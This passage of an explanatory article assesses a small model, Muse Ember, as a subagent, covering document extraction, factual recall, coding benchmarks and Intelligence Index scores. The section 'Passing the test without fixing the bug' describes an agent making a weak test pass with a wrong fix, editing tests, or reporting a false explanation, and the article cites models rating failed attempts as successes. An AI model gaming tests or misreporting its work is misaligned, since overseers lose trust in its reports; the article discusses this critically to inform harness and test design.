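If Wonder can write something like a hint sheet, Ember may do much better as a subagent than its 37.8% suggests. But whoever writes the sheet must already know how to do the task. Wonder would have to find out which spreadsheet held the rules, and by then it would have done much of the work itself. Hints make the most sense for repeated jobs. If the shop processes the same kind of supplier email 200 times a week, Wonder (or a person) can work out the endpoints and rules once, and Ember can follow them every time.

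Shepard and Salimans also built a set of simple workflows with explicit instructions and no misleading records. Haiku, an older small model, scored 97% on those in April, so Ember can presumably handle simple, well-specified tool calls too. The result also suggests that the benchmark's low completion rates mostly reflect difficulty with search and judgement.

### Turning a document into fields

Extraction takes a document and a *schema*, which is a fixed list of fields with a type for each, and produces a filled-in record. Suppose the shop wants to know when it can leave each of its supplier contracts. For one contract, Ember might return:

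```
{"supplier": "Harwell Packaging",
 "notice_days": 60,
 "notice_page": 14,
 "notice_quote": "not less than sixty (60) days' written notice",
 "liability_cap": "not found"}
```

The fixed format lets an ordinary program process the result. The program can reject a record if `notice_days` contains a word instead of a number, and it can search page 14 for the quotation to confirm that Ember didn't invent it. The schema should also permit "not found", for the same reason the brief about `page_bounds` permitted "unclear".

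None of this ensures that the value is right. If an amendment on page 41 changes the notice period to 90 days, Ember's record can have the correct format and a genuine quotation, and the shop will still plan to leave a month too late. To avoid this, the brief could require Ember to return every passage that mentions notice, or to report whether anything later in the document changes the clause.

A scanned page is an image, so a program has to convert it to text by optical character recognition (OCR), which may misread a digit or run two columns of a table together. Charts are harder to convert, because the height of a bar may not appear as a number anywhere on the page. Ember accepts images, so the harness can send a picture of the page along with the text for Ember to compare, but this uses more input tokens.

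Ember's million-token context window would hold most contracts many times over, so they don't need to be cut into pieces, but Ember may still miss clauses. It has to connect the question to the right passages, which is much harder for some questions than others. "What is the notice period?" usually has one answer, in a paragraph that contains the word "notice". "List every clause that limits the supplier's liability" has an unknown number of answers, and one may be in a definition on page 2 that never uses the word "liability". If Ember misses a clause, a reader can't tell from the list alone.

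A developer can split a contract into sections and have Ember answer the same question for each. Each paragraph then competes with less text for the model's attention, but a clause on page 30 may depend on a definition in a section Ember wasn't given. Sending the definitions with every section helps. A separate danger is that a document may contain instructions aimed at the model.

### GDP.pdf, AA-Briefcase and Box

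GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI, tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. Its 100 tasks cover ten fields and 4,592 pages in all. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that the evidence is spread across text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions. Surge's experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, an average of about 13 per task.

Artificial Analysis extracts the text of every page, using OCR where necessary, and sends it to the model in full. Models that accept images usually get pictures of the pages too. The model answers in one turn without tools, and a second model checks the answer against each criterion. The headline figure is the share of attempts in which the answer meets every criterion.

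At max effort, Ember and Luna each scored 22.8% and Haiku 5.5 scored 20.8%. Each model makes 500 attempts, five per task, so Ember beat Haiku by only ten attempts. The three are about equal, and these results don't justify choosing Ember over the other two for document work. Ember scores well above Luna on the Intelligence Index as a whole (36 against 28), but that advantage seems to disappear on documents.

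The strict rule makes the answers look worse than they were. To have a 22.8% chance of meeting all 13 criteria, a model would need to meet each one about 89% of the time, assuming the criteria were independent and equally likely to be met. Mistakes probably cluster in the harder documents, in which case Ember's average per criterion would be somewhat below 89%. A contract summary with one error in every nine or ten details is useful only to someone who will check it.

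GDP.pdf also gives the best reason not to rely on a large context window. Its tasks average only about 46 pages of documents, which should fill a small fraction of Ember's window, and the models receive the full text. Yet the best score in September was 33.2%, by GPT-6 Astra. Context limits can't explain most of those failures. The models had the right pages and still missed or misread something.

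In AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office projects, Artificial Analysis gives the model 91 tasks from four simulated projects. Each project lasts several weeks and has thousands of source files, such as spreadsheets, emails, interview transcripts and board papers. The model can run code for up to 500 turns and must submit finished files. Other models judge whether the work meets a list of requirements and compare its analysis and presentation with those of other submissions.

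The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Ember has 1521 and Haiku 5.5 has 1574. Under the standard chess formula, that 53-point gap means Ember would win about 42% of its contests with Haiku, but this is only a rough guide because Artificial Analysis fits its ratings a little differently.

This is a modest loss, and it may not matter much for a subagent. An AA-Briefcase task requires the model to find the relevant files, plan the analysis and write it up. In Meta's pairing, Wonder would do most of that and give Ember smaller tasks, such as finding the revenue figures in a folder of spreadsheets. AA-Briefcase is therefore a better test of Ember's ability to do the whole job than of its ability to handle these smaller tasks.

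The only account of Ember reading contracts for a real company comes from Box, a launch partner that stores and manages companies' files. Box gave Ember an early trial on its own internal test. In Meta's announcement, Yashodha Bhavnani, Box's vice-president of AI products, says that Ember can check each clause of a contract against a company's negotiating playbook and then "land on the right overall risk rating". Bhavnani says it can also screen job candidates against a detailed brief and flag borderline ones who would be acceptable as alternates.

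Those are plausible subagent tasks, and the playbook or brief supplies the standard for judging each. But Bhavnani gives no scores, and Meta selected the quotation. The claim about contracts is also narrower than it may sound, because a model can reach the right overall rating with several clauses wrong if those clauses are unimportant or if overly harsh and overly lenient ratings offset each other. A lawyer deciding which clauses to renegotiate needs the individual ratings to be right.

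### When the facts aren't in the document

Ember's weakest result is on AA-Omniscience, which tests what models know without access to tools or documents. The test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. Models can decline to answer, and the grader marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis reports that Ember answered 21.1% of the questions correctly, the lowest among the models of similar intelligence it was compared with. Haiku 5.5 got 34.7% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 50.5%. Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was 17.4%, half of Haiku's.

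The *hallucination rate* is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. It is the share of wrong answers among the remaining questions, which also include those the model answered partially or declined. Artificial Analysis doesn't give the formula in its methodology, but Ember's numbers fit this definition well. Ember got about 633 of 3,000 questions right and 2,367 not right. At a rate of 17.4%, about 412 of those 2,367 were wrong. Ember declined about 1,920, and the remaining 35 or so would be partial answers.

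Ember therefore attempted around 1,080 questions and got about 412 of them wrong, or 38%. Artificial Analysis says that Ember "rarely hallucinates", which is true in that it gives few wrong answers overall, but that doesn't make an answer from its memory reliable. Haiku's error rate is almost the same, and either model is right about 60% of the time when it commits to a full answer. Ember makes fewer mistakes mainly because it commits less often.

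For most extraction this hardly matters. If the task is to extract the notice period from a contract in the prompt, Ember has to find and copy a number, and background knowledge about Harwell Packaging makes no difference. The same is true of routing when the policy is in the prompt, and of tool calls when the agent can look up the endpoints.

Ember's factual recall matters more when the brief depends on an outside fact without saying so. "Flag any clause that's unenforceable in Texas" requires knowledge of Texas law as well as the contract, and "Convert the fee to dollars" requires an exchange rate. Even a plain extraction can depend on knowing what an industry abbreviation stands for. In these cases, Ember may leave a field empty or fill it from memory, with roughly the 60% reliability given above.

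Ember's readiness to decline could be useful in a pipeline, because Wonder can handle "I don't know" much more easily than a confident mistake, by supplying the missing fact and sending the question back. AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether Ember declines as readily when working from a long document, so a developer should test that separately by including a few questions that the document doesn't answer. When Wonder has already identified that a subtask depends on an outside fact, it's simpler to put the statute or exchange rate in the brief, or to give Ember a search tool and require it to cite what it finds.

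## Reading files, running tests and making small code fixes

When Ember sends a message to the wrong queue or copies the wrong notice period, the output usually looks fine. Mistakes in code are easier to catch because the harness can run the code. If the online shop has a good test for its search page, Ember can detect a failed edit within seconds and try something else before it reports to Wonder.

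### From a failing test to a fix

From Ember's list of calls to `page_bounds`, Wonder has worked out that the function should stay as it is and that the fix belongs in the search page. It might now send Ember a second brief:

> `test_first_page` in `tests/test_search.py` fails because the page is one item short. Fix this in `shop/search.py`. Don't change `shop/paging.py` or any test. Once the test passes, run the full suite. Report the lines you changed and the last line of output from each run.

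Ember opens the test, which searches for "mug" and checks that the first page has 20 items. Then it opens `shop/search.py` and finds the lines that choose what to show:

```
first, last = page_bounds(page, size=20)
return results[first:last]
```

Next it runs the test, and the harness returns the output:

```
E   assert 19 == 20
tests/test_search.py:14: AssertionError
```

The harness also returns an *exit code*, a number that is zero if the program succeeded and something else if it failed. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, lists exit codes, error traces, logs and file differences among the results that shape an agent's next step. Here the error is very informative. The page has 19 items, `page_bounds` returned positions 0 and 19, and in Python the slice `results[0:19]` stops just before position 19. Ember changes `last` to `last + 1`, reruns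 the test, sees it pass, runs the full suite and reports:

```
shop/search.py, line 41
- return results[first:last]
+ return results[first:last + 1]
test_search.py: 6 passed
Full suite: 412 passed
```

The job took about seven calls to the model, and none needed much insight. If Ember had wrongly subtracted 1, the next error would have been `18 == 20`, showing that it should add 1 instead. A wrong guess like this adds one edit and one test run, both at Ember's prices.

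### What a reliable test is worth

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured how well small models do with and without a reliable check. Two 9-billion-parameter models and the much larger GLM-5.2 each tried 100 command-line tasks, with 32 attempts per task. The better small model, Tmax-9B, succeeded on 55.1% of single attempts, against 72.8% for GLM-5.2, but it solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. If a perfect test picks out the successes, many attempts by a cheap model can therefore solve more tasks than a single attempt by an expensive one.

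They also tried selecting a solution without a test. Each model read the logs of 32 attempts by the other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and scored how likely each attempt was to have succeeded. Picking at random would have given a correct solution 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, reached 54.2%, and GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B had succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

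Neither of the small models is Ember, which may well be larger and better at this. The judges also had only the logs and couldn't run anything. Still, the 31-point gap between Qwen3.5-9B's own judgement and a perfect check is a strong reason to give a cheap model a test wherever possible, and to treat its claim that it fixed something as weak evidence without a test.

Small models were also poor at predicting their own success. Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of completing one task at 88% and then failed all 32 attempts. If Ember is similar, asking it whether a bug is too hard won't help much. The harness could instead count failures and return the job to Wonder after, say, three edits that don't make the test pass. This limit would also help with another common failure in the study, agents repeating a step that had already failed.

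### Passing the test without fixing the bug

The perfect check in that experiment was the benchmark's own grader, which the models couldn't see while they worked. Most projects have weaker tests. The shop's test only counts the items on page one, so Ember could also make it pass like this:

```
first, last = page_bounds(page, size=21)
return results[first:last]
```

For page one, the function now returns 0 and 20, so the slice contains 20 items and the 20th result is back. But page two starts at position 21, so the item at position 20, which is the 21st result, doesn't appear on either page. If no other test covers later pages, the full suite passes too, even though the customer's complaint is still valid. A better test would put all the pages together and check that every result appears exactly once.

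Suvarna and colleagues call this problem *weak verification*, meaning that the agent checks its work, but the check doesn't cover what has to be true for the solution to be right. It was among the most common failures for all three models, along with repeating steps and disobeying the task's instructions. The small models made all three kinds of mistake more often.

Ember could also open the test and change 20 to 19. The brief forbids this, and the harness should enforce the ban by rejecting any change to the `tests` folder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an attempt at the benchmark Terminal-Bench scores zero if the agent edits the tests, copies the reference solution or reproduces an expected value that it never computed. To check for this, a second agent reads every command and response in each attempt that passed.

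A fix can also come with a wrong explanation. After the change to `size=21`, Ember might report that the page size was set one too low. Seeing that the tests passed, Wonder could reasonably tell another subagent to raise the page size on the category page, which had no bug. The passing tests are some evidence for the edit but not for Ember's explanation. The brief therefore includes a request for the changed lines, which would let Wonder notice that 21 is a strange size for a page of 20 items.

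### Terminal-Bench 4.0: finishing a job in the terminal

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task, then runs tests on the result. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration. Judging by their names, they include repairing a payments pipeline, modelling an impeller in a design program and transcribing four-part choral music from audio. An agent has up to eight hours for each task, according to Terminal-Bench. Its team dropped tasks that all the latest models solved every time. The tests run in a separate container from the agent, which makes them harder to tamper with.

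Ember scored 40.9% at max effort. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Haiku 5.5 at 32.8% in its own run, while Meta gives Haiku 39.2%, a score from the "best published harness". Meta's higher figure for its competitor reduces Ember's lead from 8.1 points to 1.7, or roughly one task out of 66. Ember seems at least as good as Haiku at this kind of work, but how much better depends on the software around Haiku. GPT-6 Luna scored 16.4%, well behind both.

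Ember's success rate on small, well-defined bugs is probably a good deal higher than 41%, because Terminal-Bench tasks are whole jobs chosen to be hard for the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, an older small model, passed only 14.3% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 3.0, the previous version. But in August it passed 73% of its runs in a benchmark by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for web applications. One of the tasks there is to fix an open redirect, a flaw that lets a link to a trusted site send visitors somewhere else. The two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

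### FrontierCode 2.0: code that a maintainer would accept

The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a change, which takes more than passing the tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an earlier version, which graded changes using tests the agent couldn't see and criteria written by maintainers. The criteria covered whether the change behaved correctly, avoided breaking other features, built cleanly and followed the project's conventions.

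This responds to the problem with `size=21`. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark of bug fixes. A false positive here is presumably a bad change that the grading accepts. Cognition sells a coding agent and is assessing its own benchmark, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Ember scored 27.2 on version 2.0, Haiku 34.9 and GPT-6 Luna 25.2. This is the only row in Meta's results table where Ember doesn't have or tie for the best score. An attempt scores zero if it fails any check that the graders treat as blocking, and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all. Ember's average therefore means that between 27% and 39% of its attempts passed every blocking check, compared with between 35% and 50% of Haiku's.

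So at least 61% of Ember's attempts scored zero. The tasks are hard issues from real open-source projects, far harder than the one-line fix to the search page. But maintainers can object to small changes for the same reasons. Any maintainer who understood the one-line change `size=21`, for example, would reject it.

### The Coding Agent Index and the harness

Artificial Analysis also tests models inside complete coding agents. Its Coding Agent Index is a plain average of three benchmarks: FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which has 124 questions about how the code in a repository works. At Ember's launch, Ember in Muse Code scored 46, Haiku in Claude Code 37 and Luna in OpenAI's Codex 31. Artificial Analysis attributed Ember's lead to SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA and Terminal-Bench. Ember again trailed Haiku on FrontierCode.

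Those launch scores are already out of date. Later in November, Artificial Analysis switched to a harder edition of FrontierCode and stricter grading for Terminal-Bench, and everyone's score fell. The current figures are in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Code vs. OpenCode* and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex*:

| Model and harness | Index at launch | Index now | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA |
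|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember in Muse Code | 46 | 40 | 21 | 43 | 55 |
| Haiku 5.5 in Claude Code | 37 | 30 | 23 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 31 | 26 | 24 | 15 | 38 |

Ember's lead over Haiku has hardly changed, at 10 points. About seven of those come from answering questions about code and nearly four from terminal work, while Ember's slightly lower score on FrontierCode reduces the lead a little. On this evidence, Ember writes slightly worse patches than Haiku or Luna, even though its headline score is higher.

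Each of the three models ran in its own maker's harness, so a score belongs to the pair. The harness decides how the model searches, how much of a long file or test log it sees, how it makes edits and what happens when it formats a command badly. Artificial Analysis has run two other small models, Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, in several harnesses, and their index scores give an idea of how much this matters:

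| Harness | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 39 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 39 | 23 |
| Muse Code | 32 | 23 |
| Codex | 28 | 26 |

GLM-5.3-Flash's score varies by 11 points depending on the harness, slightly more than Ember's lead over Haiku, so the harness could account for part of that lead. Muse Code doesn't raise every model's score, though. GLM-5.3-Flash does worse there than in Claude Code, and Luna scores 23 in Muse Code against 26 in Codex in Artificial Analysis' *Codex vs. Muse Code*. Perhaps Muse Code suits Ember because Meta makes both. Finding out would require running Ember in Claude Code or Haiku in Muse Code, and Artificial Analysis doesn't seem to have published either result.

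This matters most to developers who plan to use Ember outside Muse Code, such as in Cline or in their own loop on the Meta Model API. Small models can score much lower in a harness that doesn't suit them. Suvarna and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B fell from 43.1% in a harness designed for small models to 25.0% in OpenHands, a general-purpose one. In a third harness, where models had to send keystrokes to a live terminal, GLM-5.2 got its best score and Tmax-9B got its worst. A score of 46 or 40 therefore can't safely be assumed for Ember in other harnesses.

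### Which coding subtasks to give Ember

Ember's best-supported use is reading code and answering questions about it. SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA tests this quite directly, since the agent has to trace the code and explain its behaviour. It fails if it changes any of the project's files. Ember scored 55%, far ahead of the other two small models. The grading is strict, as each question has about ten criteria and an answer that misses one scores nothing. Even so, 45% of Ember's answers missed something, so Wonder should ask for file names and line numbers that it can look up, as it did with `page_bounds`.

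Running tests and reporting the results is also a good fit, though the evidence comes from a different model. A full test run on a large project can print thousands of lines, of which Wonder might need ten. *Terminus-4B* (2026) describes a small model trained to run terminal commands for a larger coding agent. Using it cut token use by up to about 30% compared with using no subagent, without hurting performance on SWE-Bench Pro. The trained model often did the job better than Claude Opus or GPT-5.3-Codex, but the same model without the special training lagged behind them. Meta hasn't published a comparable experiment with Ember.

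Ember can reasonably be given small fixes if a test reproduces the bug, the brief limits which files it may edit, and Wonder or a person reads the changed lines. Reading a three-line change takes about a minute. Ember's Terminal-Bench score suggests that it can work through a long series of commands and errors, much longer than the loop in the search-page example.

The results don't support letting Ember merge its own changes or giving it work that no test covers, such as tidying up a module, changing a function that many pages depend on, or choosing between two designs. Its FrontierCode score is poor, and a plausible but wrong change can go unnoticed longest when no test covers it. Passing such work to Wonder may help less than hoped, because Wonder scores only 24 on FrontierCode in the same harness. A person should probably review these changes whichever model writes them.

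All of these coding scores are for Ember at max effort. Reducing the effort setting to save time or money will probably lower them. Artificial Analysis found a large drop for another model, GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex, which scores 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 at max effort and 41% at low effort.

There seem to be no independent developer tests of Ember as a coding subagent yet. The Ruby on Rails benchmark would be useful for this because it runs every model in the same simple harness with a single tool and grades the results with hidden tests. Its August results include Muse Spark 1.2, at 76%, but they came out three months before Ember. There is also little public evidence of Muse Code's use. Amplifying counted 568 GitHub commits attributed to it by 12 October, before Ember was available.

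In the meantime, a team can run its own evaluation fairly cheaply. It could take twenty bugs it has already fixed, restore the code from before each fix, and give Ember each bug with the test that now catches it. Comparing Ember's changes with the team's fixes would show how often Ember solves the problem and how often it only gets the test to pass.

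## Whether Ember performs as well as larger models

Meta compares Ember with two other low-cost models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Ember matches Haiku's best score and beats Luna at every reasoning setting. Neither Meta's chart nor its results table includes a flagship model.

Meta claims that no model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard scores higher than Ember for less money per task. This puts Ember on the cost frontier, but it doesn't mean that Ember matches larger models, because the cheapest model on any leaderboard is on the frontier however badly it scores.

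Scores for larger models are available elsewhere. On the current version of the Intelligence Index, the main ones are:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 57 |
| Muse Wonder | max | 44 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | max | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | max | 36.2 |
| Muse Ember | max | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 35 |
| Muse Ember | xhigh | 33.9 |
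| GPT-6 Luna | max | 27.8 |

Spark is the only larger model in the table that Ember roughly equals at the same effort. Spark's score is from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. The decimals are from Meta's chart, which uses Artificial Analysis' raw results.

### How the index adds up

According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, the index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Knowledge work consists of office projects in AA-Briefcase (15%), business-software tasks in AutomationBench-AA (5%) and long documents in GDP.pdf (5%). Coding combines FrontierCode (15%) and Terminal-Bench (10%). Science combines Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), which has 70 command-line research tasks, with 40 problems from the physics test CritPt (10%) that leading models couldn't reliably solve. The general category consists of AA-Omniscience (10% for correct answers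 and 5% for not making up answers) and HLE-Diamond (10%), a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions.

Most test scores enter the average as percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so Ember's 1521 becomes 51%.

Little of the index resembles a subagent's work. If the online shop wants Ember to sort support mail and read supplier contracts, the closest tests are AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, which together make up a tenth of the index. Another 35% consists of physics problems, research jobs and exam questions, which nobody following Meta's advice would give to Ember.

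However, the score is fairly hard to inflate, because developers can't easily train a model on questions they haven't seen. Tests with private tasks or answers make up 60% of the current index, up from 40% in the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 4 September.

### One point and eight points

A model gains one index point if it scores one percentage point higher on every test. If it improves on only one test, it needs to score 10 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench (about seven more of the 66 tasks) or 20 higher on AutomationBench-AA for the same gain.

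A one-point gap can easily be due to chance. If the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error of Ember's 40.9% could be as large as 6 percentage points, or 0.6 index points. Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt also have few tasks, and each could add slightly more uncertainty to the index than Terminal-Bench does. Each model's total is probably uncertain by about a point, though some of this uncertainty cancels out when two models attempt the same tasks.

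Published scores also vary by about this much. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 when Artificial Analysis launched the current version in October and 33 in its article on Ember two weeks later. Spark 1.3 is listed at 37 on one page and 36 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*. The firm regraded CritPt for every model in November, which may explain some of the variation. Haiku's 0.4-point lead over Ember and Spark's lead of about one point are best treated as ties.

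Wonder's eight-point lead is too large to be due to chance. It is equivalent to a lead of 8 percentage points on every test. Because Ember and Wonder tie on AutomationBench-AA, Wonder's average lead on the other tests is slightly larger. In October, the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the best model from any company other than Anthropic and OpenAI, was also eight points.

Whether Ember matches a larger model can depend on reasoning effort. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at max effort but only 35 at low effort, which is about what Ember scores at its highest setting. That could fairly be called matching a larger model, but Opus 5.5 can score 23 points higher at max effort when a task needs it.

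### Equal totals, unequal skills

Ember and Haiku have nearly the same total but get there differently. Multiplying each gap by the test's weight shows how much it adds to or subtracts from Ember's total relative to Haiku's:

| Test | Weight | Ember | Haiku 5.5 | Effect on Ember's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 10% | 21.1% | 34.7% | −1.4 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 27.2% | 34.9% | −1.2 |
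| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 1521 | 1574 | −0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 22.8% | 20.8% | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 40.9% | 32.8% | +0.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, not making answers up | 5% | 82.6% | about 65% | +0.9 |
| The other four tests together | 40% | | | about +0.7 |

The last row is the remainder needed to reach the overall gap of 0.4.

Ember falls furthest behind on factual recall and mergeable code, so a team that needs contracts read and a team that needs patches could reasonably choose different models, even though both models score 36.

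Averaging within a category also hides differences. Raschka, a researcher who keeps an online gallery of model designs, uses the index weights to calculate a score for each category. Ember and Haiku get similar coding scores, 32.7 and 34.1, even though Haiku is almost 8 percentage points ahead on one of the two coding tests and Ember is about 8 ahead on the other.

Larger models are also uneven across benchmarks. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall but had the best score on Terminal-Bench, at 67%.

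### Why July's scores look so high

The older Muse Spark 1.1 model scored 51 in July (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026), which would seem to put it 15 points ahead of Ember.

The two scores come from different versions of the index. The 51 is from version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June. Ember's 36 is from version 5, which the firm announced on 27 October, 13 days before Ember's release. Between the two versions, the firm removed or replaced several tests that had become too easy. Spark 1.3 had scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions no longer in the index, and 85% on an older version of Terminal-Bench.

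The effect is clearest in the scores of a single model. Muse Spark 1.3 at max effort scored 62 on 2 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). It scored 48 later that month under Artificial Analysis' version 4.3, and it now scores 37.

Readers also can't adjust the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the drop varies by model. GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, fell from 60 to 32 over the same period, three points more than Spark lost.

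Comparing 51 with 36 probably even ranks the two models in the wrong order. In September, Spark 1.3 scored nine points higher than Spark 1.1 on the same version of the index. Spark 1.3 is now about a point ahead of Ember, so Ember would most likely beat Spark 1.1 if both were run on the current tests. Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparing models over time. For Intelligence Index scores, the safest habit is to record the version and date next to each one, as Raschka does.

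### Meta's results table

Meta's table compares all three models at max effort on nine named benchmarks and the Intelligence Index. The last column below is partly an inference. Meta adds "-AA" to some of the benchmark names, apparently to mark runs by Artificial Analysis, and most of those figures match the firm's published ones.

| Benchmark | Ember | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
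| AutomationBench-AA | 37.8 | 13.9 | 20.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam | 61.6 | 57.0 | 57.1 | Not given in the table |
| Personal Superintelligence Index | 46.8 | 36.1 | 37.0 | Meta |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 16.4 | Mixed |
| Coding Agent Index | 46 | 37 | 31 | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 25.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDP.pdf | 22.8 | 20.8 | 22.8 | Artificial Analysis |
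| OSWorld 2.1, partial credit | 69.5 | 68.9 | 50.5 | Not given in the table |
| OSWorld 2.1, all or nothing | 33.8 | 27.8 | 17.0 | Not given in the table |
| PerceptionBench, with tools | 80.6 | 78.6 | 62.8 | Not given in the table |
| Intelligence Index | 36 | 36 | 28 | Artificial Analysis |

Ember scores highest on seven of the nine benchmarks, ties with Luna on GDP.pdf and loses to Haiku on FrontierCode. That's a strong record for a model at this price, but some of the seven wins are more convincing than others.

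The Personal Superintelligence Index is Meta's internal composite measure of personal and knowledge work, so outsiders can't rerun it. Excluding it, Ember leads on six of the remaining eight benchmarks. The Coding Agent Index isn't independent of the other rows, because Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode make up two-thirds of it.

Some of the margins are also small. Haiku scores within two points of Ember on Terminal-Bench and PerceptionBench. On OSWorld, where a model operates ordinary desktop programs, Ember leads Haiku by 0.6 points when partial credit is given, but by 6 points when only fully completed tasks count.

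Meta doesn't seem to have picked low scores for its competitors. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes using either a rival's published score or Meta's reproduction of it, whichever was more favourable to the rival. Meta's use of the higher Terminal-Bench score for Haiku fits that approach. Meta refers readers to a separate evaluation report for the methods behind Ember's results.

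The more important limit is that Meta's chart shows Ember only at its top two effort settings. In the same chart, Haiku's score drops to 29.6 at high effort and 24.6 at medium effort. Ember's score may fall similarly at lower settings.

### Compared with other cheap models

The claim that Ember performs as well as other low-cost models is well supported, because Artificial Analysis ran the models itself, largely on private tests. Ember is level with Haiku overall and eight points ahead of Luna, and Wonder leads Ember by the same margin. Ember also beats GLM-5.3-Flash, which scores 28, and is a little ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores 33. According to TrustList, the median for comparable models is 24.

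### Compared with larger models on narrow, repeated work

How Ember compares with Wonder matters most for pairing the two, and the public evidence that Ember performs as well as Wonder is mixed. The best support is their tie on AutomationBench-AA.

Larger models do much better than Ember on the other tests closest to its advertised jobs. When version 5 launched, Muse Wonder Full had the best score on GDP.pdf, with 33% against Ember's 22.8%. Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode, against Ember's 27.2%, and Kimi scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, 26 percentage points above Ember.

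Those tasks are hard, though, and most subtasks are much easier. Almost any current model can run a test and copy out the error message. If Ember and Wonder both succeed nearly every time, Wonder's extra ability makes no practical difference. This is probably the best argument for using Ember, but there don't seem to be any published results comparing the two on easy tasks.

Small differences can also add up when an agent repeats a step many times. Suppose Wonder routes 99.5% of messages correctly and Ember routes 98%. Over 1,000 messages, Wonder would make 5 mistakes and Ember would make 20. A 66-task benchmark is too small to reliably detect that gap, but a developer could find it by testing both models on 1,000 old messages whose correct queues are known.

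Artificial Analysis has another composite, the Decision Index, that is closer to this kind of work. One of its tests requires models to make decisions about 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers and extract facts from them. Another checks whether a model makes the same decision when the options are reordered or reworded, which is relevant to its use as a router. For sorting mail or reading invoices, a model's Decision Index score should be a better guide than its Intelligence Index score.

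A subagent also has to stay within its role. Meta trained Spark 1.1 to do this and to return control when a decision exceeds its permissions, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index directly measures either behavior, so Ember could match Spark's score and still be a better or worse subagent.

### Compared with larger models in general

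The evidence doesn't support the claim that Ember generally performs as well as larger models. Ember scores eight points below Wonder, and in October it scored 14 to 22 points below the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The best counterexample is Spark 1.3. Its token prices are roughly ten times Ember's, and in early September only Anthropic's Fable and Opus models scored higher. Ember, Meta's smallest model, matched its score two months later, which is real progress. But Spark no longer represents larger models very well. Its score of 37 is below the median of 44 for models in its price range, and Artificial Analysis now lists it as deprecated and suggests Wonder instead.

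Meta has given a reason to be careful with ties like this one. In its October announcement of Wonder, it wrote that two models often have similar benchmark scores even though one handles a much wider range of unfamiliar tasks. Meta tested Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it hadn't. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than expected from Spark's results, even after allowing for Wonder Full's higher scores on the targeted ones.

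That comparison didn't include Ember, which wasn't out yet. If larger models do tend to have more breadth, Ember may be weaker than Spark on unfamiliar work despite having almost the same index score. In the online shop, running a standard Python test suite is a very familiar task. Editing the configuration of a stock system that a former employee wrote in a home-made language is much less familiar, so it's worth trying on both Ember and a larger model before leaving it to Ember.

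## What one subtask costs

Trying a step on Ember first is cheap. A coding subtask in which Ember makes 30 calls costs about 1.6 cents. The same tokens would cost about 30 cents on Muse Spark 1.3 and 67 cents on Muse Wonder. Ember's price advantage over Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna is smaller and depends on the job, and sometimes one of them is cheaper.

### Three prices

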